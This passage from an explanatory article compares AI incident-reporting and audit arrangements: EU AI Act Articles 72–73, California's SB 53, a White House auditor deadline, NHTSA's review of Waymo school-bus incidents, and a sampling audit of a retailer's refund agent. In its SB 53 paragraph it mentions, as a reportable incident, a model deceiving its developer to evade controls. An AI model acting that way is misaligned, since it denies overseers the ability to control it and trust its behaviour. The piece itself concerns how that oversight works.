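Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident, then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. Like the monitoring duty in Article 72, these duties will have little practical effect until the main high-risk rules apply.

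SB 53 is already binding, but its definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A fall in coding quality like the one at Anthropic would not count. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

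The White House announced the auditor deadline on 3 December 2026. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls exist, so early audits may have no common criteria. An auditor could easily confirm that a company has a safety team and a written procedure, but this would show only that the controls were installed. To find out whether failures have become rarer, the auditor would need the company's incident counts, the exposure behind them and permission to run its own replays.

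NHTSA's school-bus query comes closer to that standard because it examines what caused the incidents that happened after the remedy. The regulator can do this partly because schools reported the incidents independently (19 in Austin and six in Atlanta, by St-Pierre's account), so it did not have to rely on Waymo's count.

None of these arrangements covers the refund agent. Once a year, the retailer could ask its accountants to draw their own sample of 300 refunds and check them against the warehouse records. The accountants would report the result to the chief executive before the risk acceptance comes up for renewal. At the normal error rate, they would expect to find about three incorrect refunds.
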